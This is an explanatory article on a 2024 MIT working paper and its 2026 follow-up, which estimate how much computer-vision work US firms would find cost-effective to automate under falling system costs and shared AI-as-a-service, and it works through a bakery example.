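# Maja Svanberg's scenarios for faster AI automation: falling costs and AI-as-a-service

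## How the model decides whether a task is worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* is a January 2024 working paper by Maja Svanberg, Wensu Li and colleagues about which tasks US firms would save money by automating with computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images and video. The authors found that such tasks account for 23% of what firms spend on wages and benefits for work that computer vision could in principle do. They then used a single cost model to estimate how fast that share would grow if systems became cheaper or if many firms shared one system.

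The work began as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, Svanberg (2023) compared the cost of AI systems with workers' pay and found that the systems would be cheaper than workers only in the very largest enterprises. Svanberg, a former data engineer, told MIT's Technology and Policy Program of plans to spend that summer finishing the larger project behind the thesis. Svanberg wrote the resulting paper with Li and Neil Thompson of MIT (Thompson had supervised the thesis), Martin Fleming of The Productivity Institute and Brian Goehring of IBM's Institute for Business Value. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for it.

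Most earlier studies of AI and jobs measured exposure, meaning whether AI could technically do a task, whatever the cost. Svanberg and colleagues cite one estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. That estimate doesn't cover when the tasks would be automated or whether anyone would pay to automate them. The share of tasks that are affordable to automate can be much smaller than the share that are technically possible. Outside computer vision, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reports that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, but compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

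### The decision rule

In the model, a firm automates a task if computer vision could do it and the system would cost the firm less than the people who do it now. The model applies this test to each firm separately, so the same task can pass at a hospital chain and fail at a small clinic. The 23% figure is the total pay for tasks that pass, across all firms, divided by the pay for all vision tasks.

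Comparing costs alone only makes sense if the worker and the machine do the task equally well. Svanberg and her coauthors therefore model a system that is exactly as accurate as the least accurate worker a firm would still keep on the task. They argue that a less accurate system would not replace anyone, since a person who performed that badly would lose the work. A more accurate system is possible, but accuracy gets expensive so quickly that a system that is just accurate enough should become worth buying first.

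This is a reasonable way to study replacement, but it leaves out firms that buy a mediocre system and keep people for the hard cases. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up by Svanberg's co-authors Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, allows for that and finds a firm-level share of about 11%. The rule also ignores side benefits. For example, a factory could run a vision system through an extra night shift without hiring, while human inspectors can do other jobs when work is slack. When Svanberg and colleagues tested how much this might matter by assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share rose from 23% to 30%.

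Labour costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of work, since twice as much inspection needs twice as many inspector-hours. A firm pays most of an AI system's cost before the system inspects anything, so the system's average cost per inspection starts far above the human cost and falls as the firm spreads the initial outlay over more work. The amount of work at which the two costs are equal is the minimum viable scale. Below it, keeping the workers is cheaper. The idea comes from Borge's earlier MIT thesis, *Deep pockets* (2022), which also showed that higher accuracy raises the break-even point.

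### What a system costs

The model totals everything a firm would spend on a system over an assumed five-year life, in today's money. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

System cost = B + D + T + Σ (t = 0 to 4) [ (M + K × D) / 1.05^t + (R + K × T) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t ]

B is the cost of the engineering work to build the system. D is the cost of labelled example images, and T is the cost of the computing used to train on them. Both D and T are for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing general model on one task. The sum covers the yearly costs of maintenance (M), the computing that runs the system (R), and retraining. K is the number of retrainings per year, which is one in the base case. Retraining is needed because the system becomes less accurate as real-world conditions change from those in the training images. The authors assume that each retraining takes about as much data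 and computing as the first round.

Dividing by 1.05 for each year that passes is the 5% discount rate, which makes a later dollar count for less than a present one. The 1.22 reflects the assumption that computing gets 22% cheaper a year. (Dividing by 1.22 is strictly an 18% fall, but computing is so small a part of the bill that this hardly matters.)

The model uses engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, whatever the task. Both figures come from a single project, which built a system to forecast numbers over time rather than a vision system. The building cost covers six months of work. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for about four-fifths of it, and four of the client's own engineers account for most of the rest. A firm with a cheaper team would pay considerably less, so the building cost is one of the less certain figures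 in the model.

The data cost depends on how accurate the system has to be. The model uses a statistical relationship from *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024) between a system's error rate, the number of training images and the difficulty of the task. The relationship is a power law, and by its coefficients, halving the error rate takes roughly 280 times as many images. A system that sorts pictures into two equally common classes would need about 100 images for 90% accuracy, 29,000 for 95% and 8 million for 97.5%.

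Computing costs very little by comparison. Svanberg and her coauthors estimate 34 cents per hour for a modest graphics processor in the cloud, or 40 cents including idle time. At that rate, their formula implies that fine-tuning on a million images costs a little over a dollar. For running the system, they assume one processor-hour for every hour of human work replaced, which they consider an upper bound. That comes to $800 a year to replace the inspection work of one full-time employee.

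### Where the inputs come from

The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations and more than 19,000 tasks. The authors searched it by hand for work that a camera and an image-recognition system could take over, and found 420 vision tasks, 414 of them in non-farm business. They left out driving and flying, which need far more than vision, and work whose criteria change each time, such as checking how costumes look on stage for a new production.

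O*NET does not record how long each task takes, so the authors used its ratings of each task's importance to the job to divide a worker's pay among tasks. If a baking assistant had only two tasks, rated 5 and 3, the first would account for five-eighths of the pay. This workaround is common in the field, but it can give too much weight to important tasks that take little time.

To learn how accurate a system must be, the authors used Prolific, an online platform for recruiting survey participants, to survey people who knew each job. They asked for the highest error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified. They collected an average of nine answers per task. For 33 tasks, they found nobody suitable and used the average accuracy required for the other tasks, 92%. The same people rated how hard it would be to collect images of the work and records of the right answers, and the authors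 converted those ratings into dollars per image. Pilot surveys did not produce reliable answers about how many categories a system would have to tell apart, so the authors estimated that themselves.

The wage data are 2022 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the authors multiply by 1.449 to include benefits and other employment costs. Firm sizes come from the Census Bureau. No public source gives the number of people in each occupation at each firm, so the authors assume that a business with one site has equal numbers of workers in ten occupations, and that businesses with more sites have more occupations.

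The biggest gap in the evidence is at accuracies above 95%. Thompson and colleagues had no observations in that range, but about 40% of the vision tasks require it. Estimates for those tasks rely on extending the curve beyond the data, where it is steepest. The curve is also based on only 48 results from one earlier research paper and eight projects at IBM clients. Six more client projects were held back as a test, and the curve predicted five of them roughly right. Svanberg and colleagues tried other published curves and reported no substantial change in their results, but they concede in their discussion of limitations that the choice of curve can have more substantial effects.

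### A worked example: the bakery

The paper opens with a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking that ingredients are fresh makes up about 6% of a baker's work, according to O*NET ratings. A camera system that took over the checking would therefore save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year. Svanberg and colleagues note that the system would cost far more than this. Their example ends there, so the rest of the calculation below applies their formulas to the same bakery as an illustration, and its results are not from the paper.

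The $48,000 very probably includes benefits already. The paper calls it a typical salary, which would mean adding benefits, but Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary written by some of the same authors, describes it as average annual compensation. That description fits the official figures better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the mean wage of bakers at $34,140 in May 2022, and applying the 1.449 multiplier gives about $49,500.

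On that reading, five years of savings are worth about $65,000 today. Building and maintaining the system for five years costs about $2.87 million in engineering alone, about 44 times the savings. The bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even. If the $48,000 were salary only, the savings would be worth about $95,000 and engineering would cost 30 times as much. Automation would still not be worthwhile for a corner bakery, which would need 152 bakers to break even.

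Data costs can change the break-even point much more than benefits do. Suppose each labelled image costs $1 and the system only has to tell good ingredients from bad. At 95% accuracy, buying the images and replacing them yearly would raise the break-even point only slightly, to about 230 bakers. At 97.5%, it would jump to about 3,700. Whether a large industrial bakery should automate can therefore depend on a small disagreement about how many bad ingredients a baker may miss. The higher figure comes from a part of the curve that no data supports.

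The model assumes that a firm has ten equally common occupations, so a single-site firm with 220 bakers would have 2,200 employees. In actual bakery and tortilla manufacturing, bakers are about 21% of the workforce, so a firm of roughly 1,000 people would have enough of them. The model therefore probably makes automation look harder than it is for specialised firms like this one. Firm size still matters, though. *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson 2026, written with Damian Saccocio) contrasts the corner bakery with a factory that makes more than 70 million loaves a year, where the same system might well pay for itself.

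### The baseline result

Svanberg and colleagues ran this comparison for all 414 tasks across US non-farm business. They found that 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer could cost-effectively automate.

Counting jobs overstates the effect, because vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of the work in any occupation. The authors prefer to count pay. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all compensation in US non-farm business, and those that are cost-effective to automate account for 0.4%. Based on unrounded figures, the cost-effective tasks make up 23% of the pay for vision tasks.

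The 23% is easy to misread as a share of jobs. Stackpole wrote in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, a summary for MIT's business school, that cost and technical barriers could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged in the near term. By the paper's count, 92% of jobs contain no vision task worth automating, and in most of the other 8% the worker would still have plenty of other work to do.

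The savings are also concentrated in a few sectors, mainly retail, health care, and transport and warehousing. These sectors have the most vision work, and retail and transport include some of the country's largest employers. In other sectors, people keep doing most vision tasks until systems get cheaper or each system replaces more work.

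## What happens if AI systems get cheaper

The 23% figure reflects what AI systems cost in about 2022 and 2023. Svanberg and colleagues tested how much it depends on those costs by changing their assumptions one at a time, then several at once. They also simulated twenty years of steadily falling costs.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Svanberg and her coauthors tested seven inputs to their model, changing one at a time. For each, they tried one value that makes AI cheaper and one that makes it more expensive.

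| Input | Cheaper AI | Base case | More expensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One-fifth of base | $1,765,000 to build, $242,840 a year to maintain | Double |
| Data, per labelled image | Half of base | Survey-based price for each task | Double |
| Computing, per processor-hour | $0.10 | $0.34 | $1 |
| System life | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| Retraining | Never | Once a year | Every two months |
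| Accuracy, for a task that needs 95% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Complexity (categories to tell apart) | Authors' low estimate | Midpoint | Authors' high estimate |

No single change raised the share above 33%. Accuracy, data and engineering made the most difference, and many of the other changes had little effect.

Halving the price of data is a mild test for a number that comes from a survey. The number of images needed rises so steeply with accuracy that, by the paper's formula, halving the price saves a firm about as much as letting the system make 5.4 mistakes per hundred instead of 5. Lowering the accuracy requirement from 95% to 90% is a much harsher test, because it cuts the number of images more than 200-fold. Even that left the share at 33% or lower, so cheap data doesn't help much while firms still pay the full engineering bill.

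Svanberg and her coauthors also varied the benefits, from systems worth one-eighth as much as the workers they replace to systems worth eight times as much. They measured a worker's value by pay, on the usual economic assumption that firms pay workers what their work adds. Doubling the value gives the 30% mentioned earlier. In this model, doubling a system's value has the same effect as halving its cost, so 30% is also the result if every cost halves at once, a case the cost tests leave out.

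### The bare-bones scenario

In the bare-bones scenario, a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) either fits the task as is or can be adapted with data and hardware the firm already has. The firm pays nothing for data or computing, only for a small team, mainly two engineers who spend 80% of their time on the project for six months. Building the system costs $165,000, and maintaining it costs $122,840 a year.

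Even with the bare-bones system, firms could profitably automate only 49% of vision tasks, measured by pay. At the paper's 5% discount rate, the system costs about $723,000 over five years, with more than three-quarters of that going to maintenance. That is still 11 times what the system would save the corner bakery. A bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even, compared with 220 in the base case.

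The bare-bones result also shows how much the cost of data matters. In the earlier test with engineering at one-fifth of its base cost, engineering costs about $574,000 over five years, which is less than the bare-bones team costs. Yet the share in that test was no higher than 33%, because firms still had to buy images. Computing was already very cheap, so most of the gap between 33% and 49% must come from making data free.

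### Why large cost cuts bring modest gains

Vision work is spread thinly over many firms, and the pay at stake varies enormously by firm and task. Svanberg and colleagues find that even a $1,000 system would not be worth buying for tasks that take up little of a low-paid worker's time in a small firm. Other tasks would justify a system costing more than $100 million, because a large firm employs many well-paid people to do them.

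As systems get cheaper, automation becomes worthwhile for smaller amounts of work. Cutting a system's cost from $10 million to $1 million makes one group of tasks worth automating, and the next group requires another tenfold cut, to $100,000. Svanberg and her coauthors conclude that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. As a rough guide to the rate, halving all costs in the value test adds about 7 percentage points to that share.

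The same pattern explains why the authors aren't worried about having left taxes out of the model. The US tax system arguably favours machines over workers, but they expect that even a 25–30% tax on labour would change the overall results only slightly.

### Twenty years of falling costs

The simulations run from 2022 to 2042. In each one, the cost of the whole system falls by a fixed percentage every year while the rest of the model stays the same. According to the Brookings summary, almost any technical advance, not just cheaper hardware, counts as a cost reduction here, because firms could already reach nearly any level of performance if they paid enough.

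| Yearly fall in system cost | Cost in 2042 compared with 2022 | Vision-task pay that is cost-effective to automate | Years until the corner bakery breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one-millionth | Half by 2026 | About 5 |
| 20% | About 1/87 | The process takes decades | 15 to 17 |
| 10% | About one-eighth | Less than half in 2042 | 32 to 36 |

The last column continues the bakery illustration and is not from the paper. The shorter times are for closing the 30-fold gap between engineering costs and savings, and the longer times are for closing the 44-fold gap. If costs fall 50% a year, the two times differ by only about six months.

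The paper gives no halfway date for the 20% case. If the share rises 7 percentage points each time costs halve, it would reach half in about 2034. The same rule of thumb gives 51% in 2026 for the 50% case and 44% in 2042 for the 10% case, both in line with the paper's results.

If costs fell by 50% a year, some tasks would still be cheaper to leave to people in 2042, which is strange because the $2.87 million engineering bill would by then have shrunk to less than $3. The amount of data required is probably the reason. For a task that needs 99% accuracy, the paper's curve implies more than ten billion images, even if the system only has to choose between two answers. That is far outside the range of the data behind the curve, so the last tasks to be automated in the simulation are probably last more because of the curve than because of the work involved.

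The fastest scenario has now reached its halfway date, so actual costs can be compared with its schedule. If costs had halved every year for four years, a typical system would now cost about $110,000 to build and $15,000 a year to maintain. If costs had fallen 20% a year, building one would now cost about $720,000, and at 10% a year, about $1.16 million.

### The slowest-falling cost sets the pace

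The simulations assume that all costs fall together, but Svanberg and colleagues don't expect that to happen. Computing is only one of the costs, so they disagree with the writer Martin Ford, who argued in 2015 that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, would make automation spread quickly. Data may get cheaper as firms record more of their work, and engineering may get cheaper as tools improve and more people learn to use them, but Svanberg and colleagues think both are harder to predict. They expect the cost that falls most slowly to set the overall pace.

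Suppose, for example, that data and engineering each make up half of a system's cost, and that data gets 50% cheaper every year while engineering gets only 10% cheaper. The total falls by 30% in the first year. In the sixth year it falls by just 12%, because data already costs almost nothing and further price drops save the buyer little.

Maintenance is a similar bottleneck in the paper's engineering figures. Even if building a system were free, maintaining it for five years would cost about $1.1 million, or 38% of the original engineering cost. In the 50% scenario, the total would already have fallen to about 6% of that cost.

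### Prices per use have fallen much faster than 50% a year

Most recent evidence on AI costs concerns the price of using a general model. Researchers typically pick a test score and track the cheapest way to reach it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Thompson and colleagues (2025) did this for science, mathematics and programming tests, and found that the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute roughly a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

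Later estimates of the fall in price are in the same range or higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that prices have fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an example from that report. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. By mid-2026, another OpenAI model could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

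These figures may overstate what a typical customer gains. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a rough range of five- to tenfold a year, but notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a broader method, a price index that covers text and code models across the market and adjusts for each model's capability. The price per token, the unit of text that providers charge for, fell by about 40% a year on this index from January 2025 to July 2026, with all of the fall coming in 2025 on the central estimate. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, although the data covered too few models to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

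The disagreement matters little here because the price per use is a tiny part of a system's cost in the model. For a system that took over ingredient checks from five bakers, computing would cost about $240 a year, while maintenance would cost $242,840. Even a 13-fold drop in the computing cost would not change the bakery's decision.

Price per use could matter more for firms that use a large general model instead of building a small specialised one. Those firms benefit from falling prices if last year's performance is good enough. Firms that need the best model available may not benefit, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

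### Engineering costs are harder to track

None of these studies measures what firms pay engineers to build and maintain a system. The nearest evidence comes from a programming test used by Gundlach and colleagues. The price of achieving a given score on it fell about as fast as on the science and mathematics tests, although that estimate rests on only 21 price observations. So AI help with writing code is probably getting cheaper.

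Cheaper code wouldn't make the other steps much faster, though. Someone would still have to decide where the cameras go and how many errors are acceptable, collect and label the images, and connect the system to the rest of the production line.

Maintenance would have to change the most. In the base case, it takes about 14 months of engineer time a year. A firm paying the same rates would need to cut that to less than one month to be on the 50% path today.

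### Can foundation models do without fine-tuning?

Firms could skip much of this work if they could use a general model without fine-tuning it. They would also avoid the cost of data for fine-tuning. Svanberg and colleagues give two reasons to think this won't happen in every case.

One obstacle is missing data. Many vision tasks aren't recorded on camera, and firms may refuse to share the images they do have. Svanberg and her coauthors describe an industrial manufacturer that wanted to identify its broken parts from customers' photographs so that it could ship the right replacements. They think the developer of a general model is unlikely to have enough pictures of that firm's products, let alone every firm's.

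This is still a serious obstacle, but less so than in January 2024. A firm can now give a general model reference pictures of its parts along with the customer's photograph, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on those parts. This works only if the model can tell similar parts apart reliably enough.

The price studies don't answer that, because they cover science, mathematics, programming and games rather than visual inspection. Epoch AI describes small, cheap models as brittle, which is a reason for caution. An inspection system has to be consistently right on slightly different images, and a model can score well on a benchmark without being that dependable.

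The authors' other reason was that progress in foundation models would slow, because the cost of training vision models would climb into the billions of dollars for small improvements. So far this looks wrong for general models, which have kept improving quickly while the price of any given level of performance has fallen steeply. The authors were right that improving the best models is expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on running the models. But that spending has bought large improvements. None of this evidence is about vision, though, so progress there may have been slower.

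### Which rate looks most realistic?

None of these measurements covers the full cost of a vision system, so they aren't evidence for one of the three rates over the others. By most estimates, the price of using a general model has fallen faster than even the 50% scenario assumes. But for tasks that still need a custom system, most of the cost is data and engineering. The studies don't show that these costs have fallen to a sixteenth of their 2022 level, as the 50% scenario requires, or rule out a fall of only 10% or 20% a year.

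Tasks that a general model can do without fine-tuning don't fit any of the three curves. Most of their data and development costs could disappear at once, in the year a model becomes accurate enough. The corner bakery would then need a camera and a general model that cost less than $14,400 a year in total, including the time someone spends setting them up and checking that they work. It would no longer have to wait for a $2.87 million project to become affordable.

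## What happens if firms share one AI system

An AI system also becomes more affordable when the cost of building it is spread over more work, either because firms grow or because many firms use the same system. In the model by Svanberg and colleagues, realistic growth in firm size changes little. If firms share a system, the tasks that are cost-effective to automate could rise from 23% to 88% of all pay for vision tasks.

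### Why bigger firms would change little

The median US employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no vision tasks are worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

This is because a large firm employs people in many different jobs. For example, by the paper's formula, a firm with 5,000 employees and 100 sites would have about 32 occupations, with about 158 workers in each. In the bakery illustration, a firm needs about 220 bakers to cover the engineering costs alone.

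Only giant firms escape this problem. According to the Brookings summary, a firm as big as Walmart, with 1.6 million US employees, could profitably automate all but 15% of its vision tasks. The paper's own wording is ambiguous and could also mean that such a firm can't profitably automate even 15%. The summary also cites Bessen and Wang's finding that 250 firms accounted for 85% of US private spending on software developed in-house from 2009 to 2018, so very few firms build on this scale.

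Svanberg and her coauthors don't expect many other firms to grow into this group. Vision tasks are a small part of most firms' costs, so a firm that automates them gains little advantage over its competitors. Specialisation wouldn't be enough either. The authors calculate that if every firm employed people in only one occupation, the value of each task would rise tenfold. By the rough rule that each doubling adds 7 percentage points, that would lift the 23% to about 46%, in an economy far more specialised than any real one. (The tenfold figure fits firms with one site. Chains would gain more.)

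### Adding up the work of many firms

With AI-as-a-service, one provider builds a system and many firms pay to use it. Examples include NavTech's tool for classifying diamonds and a self-driving platform that the chipmaker NVIDIA runs with partners.

To estimate the effect, Svanberg and colleagues apply the same cost formula to groups of firms. They add up the pay for one task across the group and compare it with the cost of building and running one shared system. If the pay is higher, they count all of it as cost-effective to automate. They do this for narrow industry groups (such as bakery and tortilla manufacturing), broader subsectors and sectors, and the whole economy.

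If the entire country shared one system per task, automation would be cost-effective for 88% of vision-task pay. That is about 1.4% of all pay in US non-farm business, compared with 0.4% when each firm builds its own system. Sharing within industry groups would produce most of this increase, so a provider could specialise in one industry group and still have most of the scale it needs.

In the bakery illustration, 44 bakeries with five bakers each could together cover the $2.87 million engineering bill. If engineering costs halved, 22 would be enough. (If the $48,000 per baker excludes benefits, the numbers are 31 and 16.) Data could make the system much more expensive. In the earlier example where checking had to be 97.5% accurate and each image cost $1, about 740 bakeries would have to join.

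### What the 88% assumes

The 88% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Reaching it would require one system to handle every instance of a task and every firm with that work to join. Brookings adds that providers would have to keep prices competitive, and that the estimate leaves out their sales and administrative costs.

Whether one system can handle every instance of a task depends partly on how broadly O*NET, the government's task database, describes the task. One entry covers interpreting both X-rays and ultrasound images, but a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. If a task needs ten systems, most of the costs rise about tenfold, while the pay that automation could save stays the same. AI systems have become better at handling varied tasks, but Svanberg and colleagues point out that the cost of developing them has also risen quickly.

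Finding customers is also expensive. The authors expect inertia within firms and resistance from workers to slow adoption, and they doubt that any provider could win more than a fraction of its market. They take their figure for this from a sales blog, which reported that as few as 20% of attempts to sell IT to large organisations succeed. This is weak evidence about the long run, because a firm that turns down one offer may accept another a few years later.

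The problem is worst for small customers. The corner bakery would save at most $14,400 a year, which leaves little to pay for sales visits, installation and support. And a provider whose customers do a fifth of an industry's work can automate at most that fifth, however cheap its system is.

Firms' reluctance to share images is an obstacle here too, especially if a competitor would benefit. Some industries have set up data-sharing agreements to overcome this, including the one behind NVIDIA's self-driving platform. Svanberg and her coauthors note that government rules on data sharing could help or hinder shared AI services.

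An AI provider with no rivals could charge firms almost as much as their workers cost. Automation would still be possible, but the provider would keep most of the savings, so firms would have little reason to replace workers with AI.

### How quickly sharing could spread

Svanberg and her coauthors simulate a gradual spread from 2022 to 2042. Each system's scale starts at one firm's work and grows by a fixed percentage a year until it covers the whole market. Firms adopt the system once there is enough work to justify its cost.

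To set the order in which firms join in the simulation, the authors assume that large firms sell first to smaller firms instead of to their largest competitors, an order they describe as "anti-trust". This keeps the biggest firms in an industry from pooling their work straight away, which would make many systems affordable at once.

The table applies the three growth rates to two bakeries that each start with only their own work. The paper does not include these figures, which follow from the growth rates and the bakery illustration.

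| Yearly growth in deployment scale | Scale in 2042 compared with 2022 | Years to break even, starting with 110 bakers | Years to break even, starting with 5 bakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 14 | 78 |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 7 | 40 |
| 20% | 38 times | 4 | 21 |

A small bakery would probably buy access to a larger firm's system long before it could build its own. Svanberg and colleagues find that, across all vision tasks, 20% growth would bring significant automation within a decade, while with 5% growth automation would take decades to reach its full potential. They consider 20% very rapid, but all the growth rates are assumptions rather than measurements.

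The paper simulates wider sharing and cheaper systems separately, although both could happen at once. For the five-baker bakery, the gap between costs and savings would close in about 17 years if costs fell by 20% a year, and in about 21 years if scale grew by 20% a year. If both happened, it would close in a little over nine years. The separate simulations understate how fast automation could become worthwhile if both trends continue.

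The authors expected falling costs to increase automation more than sharing would, even though sharing has the higher ceiling in their model and automation reaches only 49% in the bare-bones scenario. They based this on their judgement of how industries work, as no simulation compares the two directly. Sharing on this scale would mean that firms outsource hundreds of small tasks to other companies, whereas each firm can adopt cheaper systems without waiting for others to join.

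General AI models have weakened this distinction. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell access to language models at a known price per use, so their customers share the development costs. When such a model can do a task without fine-tuning, the shared system is also the cheap one. But Li and colleagues add that services built for particular industries are generally not yet available, and many vision tasks may need them.

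### The risk of market concentration

Sharing one AI system could spread the benefits of AI to small firms, whereas without sharing the savings go mostly to large ones. In the 2023 thesis behind the paper, Svanberg identified data as the main cost of developing computer vision, which favours established firms because their operations already produce the images. Svanberg also warned in the thesis that more concentrated markets could shift power from workers to firms, a harm separate from automation itself. In an interview with MIT's Technology and Policy Program, Svanberg said that greater market power would be bad for consumers too.

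Svanberg proposed making it easier for firms in an industry to share data, so that newcomers could compete. This would also remove one of the main obstacles to AI-as-a-service.

The Brookings article raises a different concern, that a market might support only one provider of shared systems. Building a system is expensive but adding a customer is cheap, which could make the provider a natural monopoly. The article expects substantial consolidation, particularly in vital services such as finance, health care and travel, and calls for regulators to guard against monopolies.

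Data sharing could make this better or worse. Providers can compete if several of them can use an industry's images, but if firms send their images to only one provider, its lead will grow with every new customer. The article also suggests public support for systems whose market is too small to attract a provider, such as those designed for small health clinics.

### A 2026 estimate that allows partial automation

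The 2026 follow-up by Li and colleagues, which Svanberg did not co-author, covers the same vision tasks but allows for AI doing part of the work. For example, a system might narrow the possible diagnoses for a scan to a short list and leave the final choice to a radiologist. Each firm picks the level of accuracy that minimises the combined cost of the system and the remaining human work.

To estimate how much work the system saves, Li and her coauthors use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

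Share of visual work saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the system has processed it, and H_required is what remains after a typical worker has finished. Suppose these are 0.69, 0.30 and 0.10. The system then removes 0.39 of the 0.59 in uncertainty that the worker would have removed, and saves about 66% of the work.

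This assumes that the time a person spends working is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. The main support comes from psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when there were more possible answers. The saving could be smaller in a real workplace, because a radiologist with a short list of possible diagnoses may still have to study the whole scan.

If each firm builds its own systems, Svanberg and coauthors find that AI could cost-effectively replace work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks. Full automation makes up 2.4 percentage points of this and partial automation the other 8.4. All of it comes from a few very large employers, since more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The share rises to 96.7% if each industry group shares one system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does.

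The 10.8% doesn't mean that the original 23% has fallen since 2024, because the two papers measure different things:

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted | The whole vision task | Only the visual part of the task |
| Systems needed | One per task | One for each type of visual decision in the task |
| Required accuracy | That of the least accurate worker a firm would keep | That of a typical worker |
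| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Cost to build | $1,765,000 | $2,144,475 |
| Yearly maintenance | $242,840 | $295,123 |
| Computing, per processor-hour | $0.34 | $0.34 |

Several of these changes make automation harder to justify. Inspecting a light truck, for example, involves about 20 checks, each needing its own images and training. Partial automation has the opposite effect because it gives firms a cheaper way to start using AI. The paper doesn't separate these effects, so it is unclear which change matters most.

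The follow-up also provides no new evidence about engineering costs. Both sets of figures come from the same IBM project, and Li and colleagues raised them by about 21.5% to reflect higher pay for technical staff. They took the processor price unchanged from the 2024 paper.

The results under sharing also complicate the paper's main message, that partial automation will often be the best choice even in the long run. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an article for MIT, Krass quotes co-author Martin Fleming as saying that full automation is limited to relatively few tasks. That fits the results when each firm builds its own systems. But when one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. Sharing makes it worthwhile to pay for the last bit of accuracy, which leaves much less visual work for people.

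Li and colleagues describe sharing within an industry as realistic in the near term, a more optimistic view than the one in the 2024 paper. But their cost formula omits the cost of finding customers and persuading them to join, so the earlier doubts about coordination still apply to the 96.7% figure.

### Do firms buy AI or build it?

Official surveys show that AI use is growing, especially among larger firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used data from the same survey programme in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

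An earlier study by McElheran and colleagues, cited in the 2024 paper, found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI but that these firms accounted for 18% of employment. The employment share was about three times the share of firms, compared with less than twice in the newer data. The gap would narrow in this way if small firms were buying ready-made tools, although the surveys may define AI use differently.

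The share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of official Eurostat data by the Italian telecoms company TIM. The share grew by about 57% a year, nearly three times the fastest rate in the platform simulation. But it includes firms that use any kind of AI, and it does not measure how much work each system does.

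These adoption rates combine bought and built systems. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports who developed the AI, though its figures probably predate 2025 and appear to cover only firms that use AI. About 25% of these firms had AI developed by their own employees. The share was 22% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 34% among those with 250 or more. Large firms are more likely to build their own, as the model would predict, but most of them still rely on AI developed by someone else. The figures cover all kinds of AI, including tools that help workers without replacing any of their tasks, so they can't show how close vision systems are to the 88%.

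## Why the authors expect gradual rather than abrupt job loss

Svanberg and colleagues conclude that AI will displace a substantial amount of work, but slowly enough for retraining and other policies to limit unemployment. In *Rethinking AI's impact*, MIT CSAIL's announcement of the paper, Thompson contrasted this "more gradual integration" with the rapid job losses that people often predict. The authors reached their conclusion by comparing the work that vision systems could take over each year with the jobs that the US economy loses each year anyway.

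### The comparison with ordinary job losses

The authors' benchmark is the job destruction rate, the share of jobs lost each year at workplaces that shrink or close, before counting new jobs. It averaged 11% a year in the US private sector from 2017 to 2019. Employers created more jobs than were lost, so total employment grew by 1.6% a year. The authors left out the pandemic because it caused exceptional turnover.

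Svanberg and colleagues take the AI figures for this comparison from their simulations of falling costs. They assume that firms automate each task in the year it becomes cost-effective, and they count all the pay for that task as lost. If system costs halve every year, the loss peaks at 6–8% of vision-task pay a year. As a rule of thumb, each halving adds about 7 percentage points to the total loss, so the loss would be a little over 2% a year if costs fell by 20% a year, and about 1% if they fell by 10%. In the simulations where firms increasingly share systems, the yearly loss rises above 11% only briefly, if at all.

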